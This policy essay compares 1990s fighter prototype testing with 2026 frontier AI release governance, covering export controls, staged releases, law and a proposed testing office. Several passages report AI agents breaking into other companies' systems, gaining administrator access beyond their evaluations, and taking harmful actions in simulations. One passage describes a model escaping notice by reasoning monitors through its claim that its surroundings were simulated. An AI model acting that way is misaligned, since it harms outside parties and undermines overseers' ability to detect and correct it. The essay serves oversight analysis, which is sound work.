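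In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. However, the newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test cannot establish what they would do on the real internet.

#### How long the harm went unnoticed

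An aircraft accident is hard to overlook, but most of these incidents came to light weeks or months later. Bot Mutiny reports a gap of 84 days between the intrusion into the Medicare portal and OpenAI's message to the Australian government. Anthropic identified its January incident only in August, after its first search had missed it.

That first search covered 141,006 evaluation runs and found six that had led to intrusions, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found no further case of similar severity. Developers can therefore search a very large number of records at little expense, but someone first has to think of doing it.

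OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one team noticed agents using the message board and the internet. Axios reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. Two weeks later the agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before that break-in.

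### A crash at Edwards

On 25 April 1992, more than a year after Dem/Val ended, the second YF-22 crashed at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The test pilot, Tom Morgenfeld, was breaking off a landing approach for a demonstration when the aircraft began to pitch up and down. Each correction was out of step with the aircraft's motion and made the swings worse, and the flight control software failed to prevent this. The aircraft hit the runway and never flew again, but Morgenfeld was unhurt.

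The fault was in software, so every F-22 would have carried it if the fleet had used the same control program. Engineers changed the program years before the first F-22 flew.

The programme lost one aircraft in the accident, which happened on a runway reserved for test flights. The pilot was a professional who had accepted the risk, and nobody had to search millions of records to discover what had happened. Hugging Face's staff, by contrast, had to deal with damage from another company's test that they knew nothing about.

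Developers should not test less, because without tests people would discover the same abilities after release, when many more copies would be running. But the test itself is also a risk, and an evaluator who runs a model without safeguards needs security as good as the developer's.

### Whether a developer can restore containment

Physical limits contained the fighter, but an AI developer has to work to contain a model and has several ways to do so.

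The most direct measure is to protect the weights. A developer can limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. At 100 megabits a second, the one-terabyte file would take 22 hours to copy instead of 13 minutes, and at one megabit a second it would take 93 days. A model's answers are mostly text and need little capacity, so the developer could still serve customers under a tight limit. Moving the weights between data centres would be harder, though.

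A limit on outgoing data does not stop a thief who gets hold of the storage itself or can change the limit. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, identified 38 ways of attacking weights, including bribing staff and tampering with hardware. The incidents of 2026 showed that the intruder could also be the model itself. Before OpenAI stopped them in July, its agents had gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, tightened controls on access to weights in general and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release.

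Hosted access is a stronger safeguard than any the Air Force had. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch how people use it, suspend a customer, or withdraw the model for everyone within minutes, by choice or on a government's order. A country cannot so easily disable fighters it has sold. This is a good reason to begin with a hosted preview and not to release weights early. But withdrawing a model does not undo what users have already done with it. They keep the programs it wrote for them, and a rival keeps the answers it collected for distillation.

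Controls on chips are meant to limit how many AI agents someone can run. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and cloud companies could check who is renting large numbers of them. Such measures would make it much harder for a thief to run 10,000 agents than 50, but they would do little about a crime that needs only one server. They also become less effective as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing power. If the requirement halved every year, a thief who needs 1,600 chips today would need 400 in two years. The controls do not restrain the company that trained the model, because it already has the chips.

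The last reply is that software is easy to repair. The Air Force spent years refitting its B-1B bombers, while Anthropic revised one of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of launch, and every user got the new version at once. This is an advantage of a hosted model over a fighter, and it makes tolerable some mistakes that would be ruinous in an aircraft.

A quick repair still depends on someone noticing the fault. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. But another set of monitors, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they relied on the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. The developer can also repair only the copies it controls, so a stolen or published model keeps its faults for as long as people use it. When a model discovers a flaw in widely used software, the software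 is what needs repair, and the model's developer cannot install the fix for every organisation that runs it.

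## Who can stop a release

Premise 6 is that someone can hold a model back if testing finds a fault. Otherwise, finding the fault doesn't help. In Dem/Val the Air Force wrote the requirements, paid for much of the work, received the test results and decided what to buy. Congress and the Secretary of Defense could overrule it on money and timing, but neither contractor team could put a fighter into production without the Air Force. Nobody has all four of these powers over a frontier model.

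| Power | ATF demonstrators | Frontier models in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Air Force | The developer, plus a secret government threshold for hacking ability |
| Paying for the work | Air Force and the two teams | The developer and its investors |
| Seeing the results | Air Force | The developer, and government testers if the developer lets them in |
| Deciding what happens next | Air Force, within limits set by its superiors and Congress | The developer, unless officials find a law they can use |

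The government's share of these powers grew during 2026, partly through an executive order and partly through export controls.

### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Most of it is about defending computer networks, but section 3 deals with new AI models. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process to test models' hacking ability (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). They also had to settle how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

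In the same 60 days, the agencies were to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government.

The order allows up to 30 days of review before the partners get the model, but sets no interval between their access and the public's. It is therefore looser than the review of up to 30 days before public release that *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) describes. Because 30 days is a maximum, a two-day review would comply.

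The order also makes no provision for a bad result. If the tests show that a model is alarmingly good at hacking, the government will know, but the developer may still release it. Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

That disclaimer limits only what officials can do under section 3. It doesn't affect their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the signing.

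The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that reviews could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the reviews are too short. It also warns that government files containing sensitive details about models would attract hackers. The order provided no new funding.

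The order's largest gap is probably that it has the government assess only a model's hacking ability, although that was the most urgent concern in 2026. It would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens, or one that often ignored its instructions. The Air Force, by contrast, assessed speed, stealth, cost and management together.

### Testing agreements and a secret framework

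The government was already testing models by agreement with their developers, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which it had renegotiated, so it could now test five developers' models before release.

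By that date the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that no one else outside the developers had seen. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and the centre can test in classified environments. The government can now see much more than it could a few years ago. But one cannot tell from the number of evaluations how many changed a release, and the agreements give the centre no power to prevent one. NIST says the agreements are meant for sharing information and encouraging "voluntary product improvements".

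The framework that Trump had ordered was ready at the start of August, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The report came only days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The White House official would not explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August.

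Only companies that take part will learn the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The AI Now Institute names Meta, Google and Nvidia as further participants and complains that, judging by leaks, the framework omits many of the main safety concerns. The White House would not disclose when companies would start using the framework, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

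Developers could train their models on published test questions, and criminals could learn from them which attacks the government fears most. These are good reasons to keep the questions secret, but not the rules of the process, such as how long a review lasts and who hears about a bad result. The Air Force kept its radar measurements secret while GAO reported publicly to Congress on the programme's schedule, budget and main requirements.

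### The staged releases of 2026

Developers released several of the year's strongest models in stages. The stages varied in length, in who decided on them and in the reasons for them.

| Model | First users | Length of the restriction | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | About two months | Anthropic | A public model with safeguards, Fable 5 |
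| Claude Fable 5 | General public | Off the market for 19 days | Commerce Department | Return with new safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A few trusted partners | Unavailable for 14 days | Commerce Department | Access for more than 100 American organisations |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 partners | 13 days | OpenAI, at the government's request | General release |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Cyber defenders | 13 days | Google | Release to businesses and subscribers |

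#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic itself decided to restrict Mythos Preview and chose the first users. When it proposed adding about 70 organisations to the original 50, the White House objected. Officials cited national security and also worried that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve both its customers and the government. The second concern is one a customer would have and is unrelated to the model's safety. It was unclear what authority the White House had to limit the preview.

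#### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Willison (2026) reproduces a notice that Anthropic wrote so Claude could answer questions about what happened next. Anthropic released both models on 9 June and suspended them on 12 June to comply with export controls. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

The department had barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using the models, but had not ordered a shutdown. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, explains that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because the ban would have applied even to its own foreign employees. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known use of American export control powers in this way.

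Officials feared that hostile users could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, had found a possible way to do it. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given a detailed written explanation of its position. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and told reporters that other publicly available models already posed any risk it showed. He also said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the government's action had a factual basis.

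Anthropic then added safeguards aimed at the Amazon finding, and the department lifted the controls, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The department had let Mythos 5 back four days earlier, although it lacks the cybersecurity safeguards. Safeguards are most of the protection for a model open to the public, but a jailbreak hardly matters when the users are known American companies and agencies that already have permission to do the work it would unlock.

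This case shows that the US government can take a frontier model off the market quickly. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. But the department acted only after the public had used the model for three days, and it used a law about foreign access to deal with a fault in a safeguard. The method also worked only because Anthropic hosted the model and had not published its weights.

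#### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company had described the model and its plans to the government, which asked it to start with a small group. The model did not reach the highest level of cyber risk under OpenAI's own policy. It had found bugs in Chromium and Firefox and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not built a complete working attack by itself.

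CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Commerce Secretary, the Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director were involved. He described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. The administration approved a general release, which began on 9 July.

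Quartz observes that the government went further here than the order's voluntary review, because the process ended with a list of approved customers. No law required OpenAI to agree, but the company had just seen the Commerce Department force a rival's product off the market. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which made a quarrel with the government expensive. The request was therefore hard to refuse, and "voluntary" probably understates the pressure on OpenAI.

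#### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced on 30 September that it would keep its strongest model from the public for now, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that Google plans to release the model first to trusted cyber defenders, then to paying developers and Google AI Ultra subscribers, with no date for a general release.

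The date turned out to be 13 October, when Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* that access in the Gemini app was for people on the AI Pro and Ultra plans.

Google presented the restriction as its own decision. The government's framework had existed for two months by then, but its rules are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials reviewed Argon first or what they would have done if they had disliked the results.

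### What the stages taught

A stage is a gate only if some result would have changed the next step. Fable 5 is the clearest example, because it came off the market after someone found a weakness and returned with a repair. The evidence did not come from Mythos Preview's two months with selected partners, which could not have tested the public safeguards because Anthropic had not finished them.

Mythos Preview influenced its successor, but Anthropic added safeguards mainly because of the hacking ability it had found before the first partner got access. The preview gave Anthropic time to act on that evidence, which makes such a stage useful even if the partners report nothing new.

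Altman's account suggests that the review of GPT-5.6 Sol led to changes, but it does not specify them. On 26 June, OpenAI expected to release the model within weeks, and it did. Either a thorough review of a safe model or a formality could explain that outcome, and the same is true of Argon's 13 days. Outsiders could tell which it was if they knew beforehand what result would delay the release, which is another argument for sealed predictions or published criteria.

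Previews will also seldom reveal how someone could misuse a model, because the users are trusted partners chosen as unlikely to misuse it. They are much better placed to notice when a safeguard blocks legitimate work. OpenAI said its preview was partly meant to find such cases, and that it would use the partners' reports to reduce unnecessary blocks.

OpenAI learned about misuse mainly from people and programs that deliberately attacked its safeguards. The automated attacks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years. OpenAI also hired outside experts, who continued their attacks during the preview. A developer could do all of this without giving any customers access.

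A short preview with few users is also too small to reveal rare failures. If 20 partners in a hypothetical preview sent 2.6 million requests in 13 days without a serious failure, a public service handling 100 million requests a day could still have up to 115 serious failures daily. The number and variety of users therefore matter at least as much as the preview's length.

### Disputes over who decides

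In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that independent assessors check the evaluations while the agencies keep the final decision. The assessors would come from federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on AI developers for funding.

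The Air Force also set the standard and applied it, and Dem/Val worked reasonably well. But if the Air Force misjudged a design, it would have to fly the result for decades, whereas the NSA will suffer little if it sets its threshold badly. If the threshold is too high, hospitals and companies face attacks from models that nobody reviewed, and if it is too low, developers and their customers wait needlessly. Experts can easily misjudge such a threshold. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, expected its hardest test network to last much longer than it did.

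So the criticism has merit, but Liu's remedy is only partial, because the Defense Department would designate the assessors and the NSA belongs to the same department. The assessors would be more independent of the developers than of the government. Liu concedes that an extra assessor takes time and money but considers this manageable, because these centres already have contracts, secure buildings and qualified staff. Time may be harder to find than money, since the whole review lasts at most 30 days.

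The government has not published criteria for choosing trusted partners either. Early access is valuable because a bank that gets a model two weeks before its competitors can find and fix its own weaknesses first. OpenAI did not name its roughly 20 approved customers. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could use the newest model, without law, process or oversight.

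Officials could reply that a public list of partners would show anyone hoping to steal access whom to target. That justifies hiding the partners' names, but not the criteria for choosing them. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, so that a water company, for example, could work out whether it qualifies.

OpenAI agreed to the limits on GPT-5.6 Sol but wrote that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including defenders. It called for a repeatable process instead. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in this position, and a delay of 13 days is short. But the limits do hurt defenders, since most of the organisations that need to repair their software will never be on a list of 20. I think the delay is easy to defend for a model with new hacking abilities, but it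 is hard to defend having political appointees approve customers one at a time.

#### The testing centre's independence

According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, the administration hired a director for CAISI in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

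The agency has also stopped publishing its research. In June Gizmodo covered a directive that curbed its public reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In October the administration was planning to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

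Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress results to please the industry. Others argue that being close to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right. Officials can easily ignore a tester who has no access to them, and the Air Force's test results mattered because they went straight to the officials choosing the winner.

The Air Force was not a neutral judge either, because it badly wanted a new fighter. GAO's audits and Congress's power to refuse funding helped keep it honest. The centre's move towards the White House would be less worrying if it still published its findings, or gave the classified ones to a congressional committee, so that outsiders could check them.

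#### Testing by another government

The administration also asked developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, but has since dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on a report in the Telegraph on 11 October. The administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

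The institute cannot stop a release, so the request did not protect any American power to decide on releases. It would have removed a second opinion when the American centre had stopped publishing its own. The argument for the request is security, since every extra tester who holds a model without safeguards adds to the risk of a leak. But developers can let testers use a model on the developers' computers without handing over the weights. The episode also showed that a government can interrupt voluntary testing just by asking.

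### What the law requires before release

In September Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not explained how it will monitor the results. On 9 October his AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, a step towards binding rules. A bill in Congress would require certain models to be evaluated before release. For now, the clearest legal duties come from California and the European Union.

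California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

Under the law as passed, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played in them. It must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, including for failing to follow its own framework.

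Under the law, a developer that publishes an honest report of alarming results has met its duty to report, and no official has to approve the release. The law therefore helps people see the results but hardly helps them decide what happens next. Another problem is that the law defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer. The law does not seem to require reports on those models, although Anthropic publishes long ones anyway.

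The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level or of learning that the model will. The developer has to evaluate the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Companies that have signed the accompanying code of practice also agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks, normally by the time the model goes on the market.

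The Act does not require a developer to get the Commission's approval before release, so it is not a licensing system either. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce its powers to demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are the closest legal equivalent to the Air Force's power to say no. Unlike the American export controls, the Act was written for AI and covers risks other than foreign access. However, it applies only in the EU, so a developer that withdrew a model from Europe could keep using it in its own offices in California.

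## A demonstration phase for frontier AI, worked through

A demonstration phase would add a clearance step before release, which neither European nor American law requires. The design below needs new rules for containment, but it borrows three things from Dem/Val: the sealed forecasts, the engineers' freedom to meet requirements in their own way, and the customer's power to refuse the result.

### The rules

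A public testing office runs the phase, and two developers enrol by contract, mainly to win government customers. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal law, would bar federal agencies from using frontier models that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. Under that proposal, the government's testers could recommend changes but not block a release, whereas the contract in this design lets the office hold a model back. Anthropic also argues in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) that there should eventually be a way to block or deter dangerous releases.

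Enrolling two developers helps the office check its own tests. If both models beat their forecasts by a wide margin, the tests may be too easy, or both companies may have missed a change in the technology. If only one does, the cause is probably specific to that developer.

The office sets the requirements a model must meet, and the developer decides how to meet them. For instance, the office might require that a skilled attacker needs at least 40 hours to get past the safeguards, without prescribing a particular filter. Kapusta and colleagues suggest something similar for military AI, where a developer would have to support stated claims with evidence but could choose how to assess risk. In the demonstration phase, though, the office measures the models itself, using tasks the developers have not seen.

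The demonstration phase tests each model with and without safeguards, because models with similar knowledge can differ in how often they comply with dangerous requests. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70 to 75 per cent on questions about dangerous chemistry, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15 per cent.

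Congress, or a regulator answerable to it, sets the limits. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the public should decide how much harm is acceptable and that AI companies have taken over that decision. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of ordinary life. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk. Turning a limit into a test is technical work, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) does this for weapons of mass destruction, with criteria for who takes part in a trial, which threats it covers and how much help from the model counts.

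Before the last stage of training, each developer writes down its forecasts and publishes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the forecasts. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) provides a precedent. It predicted when an ability would appear during a language model's training, entered each forecast in a public record before collecting the data, and reported the failures along with the successes.

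Testing then has three steps, each with a gate at the end:

1. Isolation, for 30 days. The office runs the model on computers with no connection to the internet. The developer's staff may not yet use it for ordinary work.
2. Vetted users, for 21 days. The developer's staff and several hundred organisations use the model on real tasks, with monitoring, while paid attackers try to break the safeguards.
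3. General release. After 30 days the office compares monitoring data with the forecasts and decides whether the model stays on the market.

The first step resembles one in *The Frontier Scenario*, Americans for Responsible Innovation's fictional account of a company called Unicorn AI. In that account, government specialists get 30 days of access to the model without its safeguards before the company can use it internally.

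The office applies two rules at each gate. The first closes the gate if a result exceeds a fixed limit, even if the developer predicted it, because an accurate prediction doesn't make a dangerous model safer. The second closes the gate if a result is worse than the developer's forecast by more than twice the stated uncertainty, a sign that the developer misunderstands its model. Honest developers will sometimes break the second rule by chance. With two developers and three independent measures each, about 13 per cent of rounds would produce at least one false alarm.

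The office cannot close a gate for any other reason. Anthropic suggests a similar safeguard against overreach, under which an agency could act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk.

### What happens to a held model

A model that is held back can still cause harm. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that thieves could take an unreleased model's weights, whereas there is little risk that anyone will seize a drug that never reaches the market. A version of Anthropic's safety policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) therefore set conditions for storing a model as well as deploying it.

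Under this design, a developer whose model fails a gate has 24 hours to stop using it, except for diagnosis and repair that the office approves. The developer keeps two encrypted copies offline and deletes the rest. Opening either copy requires keys from both the developer and the office. The developer may not train another model on the failed model's output, because distillation would transfer the ability that the gate is meant to block. After 180 days, the developer must either submit a revised model or destroy both copies.

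Destroying the weights immediately would be safer, but then nobody could find out what had gone wrong, and few developers would enrol on those terms. The rule also has a weakness that no contract can remove, because inspectors can check storage and access logs but cannot prove that no other copy exists.

### An invented case

The companies, models and figures in this case are all invented.

Ash and Birch each enter a new model. The office measures what share of its hacking tasks each model completes with safeguards off, how long a skilled attacker needs to break the safeguards, and how often the model does something its user has not authorised. The safeguards must last 100 hours if the model completes more than 50 per cent of the hacking tasks, and 40 hours otherwise. No model may take more than 2 unauthorised actions per 1,000 long tasks.

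After 30 days in isolation, the results are as follows, with each score calculated as the error divided by the stated uncertainty:

| Measure | Ash's forecast | Ash's result | Birch's forecast | Birch's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks completed | 35% ± 6 | 38% (+0.5) | 40% ± 6 | 61% (+3.5) |
| Hours to break the safeguards | 60 ± 12 | 54 (−0.5) | 60 ± 15 | 45 (−1.0) |
| Unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks | 1.5 ± 0.5 | 1.2 (−0.6) | 1.0 ± 0.5 | 1.8 (+1.6) |

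Ash passes the first gate, but Birch fails it under both rules. Birch's hacking result is far above the forecast, and a model that good at hacking needs much stronger safeguards than Birch has built.

Birch, like Unicorn AI, gets seven days to explain. Its engineers find that a late round of training on long programming jobs had taught the model to recover from failed attacks. The small models used to make the forecast had not received that training. Birch now predicts 60 per cent, give or take 5, on a fresh set of tasks. It also spends five weeks strengthening the safeguards and predicts that they will last 120 hours, give or take 20. A two-week retest finds 63 per cent and 110 hours. The model passes on day 86 because Birch now understands what the model can do and the safeguards are strong enough for it.

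At the second step, Ash's model takes 180 unauthorised actions in 50,000 real tasks, or 3.6 per 1,000, mostly by sending emails nobody asked for. The first test could not have revealed this because the isolated environment had no email system. Ash makes the model ask before it sends anything. Over the next two weeks the rate falls to 1.1 per 1,000, and the office allows general release.

| Gate | Ash | Birch |
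|---|---|---|
| After isolation | Day 30: passes | Day 30: held; day 86: passes |
| After vetted users | Day 51: held; day 65: passes | Day 107: passes, with hacking help for vetted security teams only |
| After a month on the market | Day 95: stays | Day 137: stays, after a repair |

Birch needs the repair because on day 120 someone publishes a way to bypass its safeguards in minutes. Birch sends all cybersecurity requests to an older model for four days while it fixes the flaw. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) covers this kind of failure. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper, a hypothetical developer keeps paying people to attack its safeguards after release and promises to correct any rising risk within a month. The developer must therefore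 show that the risk would stay below its limit for that month even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. Birch would have to make the same argument before its second gate.

A real office might do worse than the invented one. If it gave Birch's model poor tools, the model might score 42 per cent and pass, and the close match with the forecast would make the mistaken result look reassuring.

### Developers outside the scheme

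One objection is that other companies will release comparable models anyway, some with open weights or from countries where the office has no power. If held back, Ash and Birch would then lose customers without anyone being protected.

How much this matters depends on how far behind the outsiders are. Suppose an open-weight model matches the hacking ability of Birch's model on day 180. Security teams among the vetted users get Birch's model on day 86, so they have 94 days to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with similar ability. With an immediate public release, defenders and criminals would have got Birch's model at the same time. But if the open-weight model arrives on day 60, the hold has left defenders without a tool that criminals already have. The contract should therefore let the office give vetted defenders monitored access to a held model as soon as a comparable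 one appears elsewhere. The office should also reconsider the hold on general release at that point, because it protects fewer people.

Banning the outsiders' models at home would have limited benefit. The US government considered restricting access to Chinese open-weight models in July 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that such restrictions would not necessarily constrain adversaries, and cites this as a reason to give defenders access to frontier AI.

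An open-weight developer could also enrol, but on different terms. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer may publish an advanced model's weights. Since users can remove the safeguards, the office would have to judge such a model on its results without them, and the developer could publish the weights only after the third gate. Ash's model might qualify at 38 per cent, but Birch's would not, however good its safeguards. Developers of more dangerous open-weight models would therefore have less reason to enrol, which a voluntary scheme cannot solve.

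### Weeks of delay

Even if nothing goes wrong, the first two steps take 51 days, so testing every model in full would be unworkable for a company that releases a new one each month. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the deeper objection that the single model is a poor unit for regulation. Thresholds written before reasoning models existed failed to cover them, and developers may one day adjust a model's weights continuously.

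Most new versions are small updates, however, and the office could give them a three-day check. Suppose a company releases 12 versions a year, two of them major. Testing all 12 in full would delay them by a total of 612 days, while two full tests and ten short checks would delay them by 132. The office should compare each update with the last version it tested in full, because ten updates that each raise a hacking score by 3 points raise it by 30 in total. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when these no longer hold. A large enough change would then trigger a new full test, whatever the company called the version.

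The office may also cause delays itself. OpenAI would let a developer release its model without penalty if the government's evaluation ran late. Khan (2026), in a critique also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that such a rule would bind developers least when the testers were most overloaded. She suggests a limited extension instead. In this design, the office gets one 14-day extension. After that, the model may go to vetted users, but general release still waits for the test. This compromise gives the office a reason to hurry, but it sometimes lets a few hundred organisations use a model before testing is finished.

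### Two favoured firms

Ash and Birch would gain a government market and a reputation for safety. Companies that propose strict rules already face suspicion that they want to benefit from them. When Anthropic's chief executive called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted to lock in its own dominance. Khan warns that audits and evaluations can act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to reach the frontier, depending on where the threshold is set and who pays.

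The best reply is to start with two companies and open the next round to any developer above a published threshold, with the public paying for the tests. By Khan's count there are only about five frontier labs, few enough for a government office to test them all. The vetted users would be chosen by published criteria, so that neither company could use early access to reward its best customers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) goes further, proposing that regulators administer the tiers of access instead of developers.

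It also helps if the office doesn't publish a ranking. It announces whether a model has passed and on what conditions, but not that Ash scored 38 and Birch 61. This keeps Birch's developer from advertising the model's hacking score and leaves each company less certain how close its rival is. Some information will still get out, because customers will notice that Birch was released six weeks after Ash.

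### Secrecy and error

When only the office and the developer see the results, nobody else can catch their mistakes. The office might have set up a test badly or given a favoured company an easier one. But publishing everything would help criminals.

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose a middle course for a scientific conference. Researchers would publish the evidence for a safety claim when that was safe, and otherwise submit it to a confidential panel for review. If even the panel could not see it, the researchers could still mention the claim, but not use it to justify releasing a model. Applied to the invented case, this means that a second assessor must be able to rerun Birch's hacking test before Birch's model can pass.

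The second assessor should come from outside the office. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed federally funded research centres for a similar role, and Anthropic suggests assigning evaluators at random so that companies cannot choose a lenient one. The assessor would publish its conclusions and any disagreement with the office, leaving out dangerous details. The developer would get written reasons for a hold and could challenge them in court.

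Outside checks also have limits. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and consider the top two infeasible for now. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. A hash of the weights would at least let the assessor confirm that the model on sale uses the weights the office tested, but it would not cover the safeguards around the model.

### Staged release by one lab

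Birch could run the stages by itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that developers first release a system with weaker abilities or fewer tools, then use the time before the full release to find misuse and see how well the safeguards work. Suppose Birch's own testers, whose tools are less effective than the office's, get the model to complete 47 per cent of the hacking tasks. That is under the limit of 50 per cent, so Birch runs a three-week preview and releases the model on day 21, with safeguards that a skilled attacker can break in 45 hours.

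Customers get the model 86 days sooner, and Birch does not have to hand an unprotected model to anyone. But Birch may never learn that it underestimated the model by 14 points. It had also forecast 40 per cent, and because no outsider held the forecast, it could easily dismiss a miss of 7 points.

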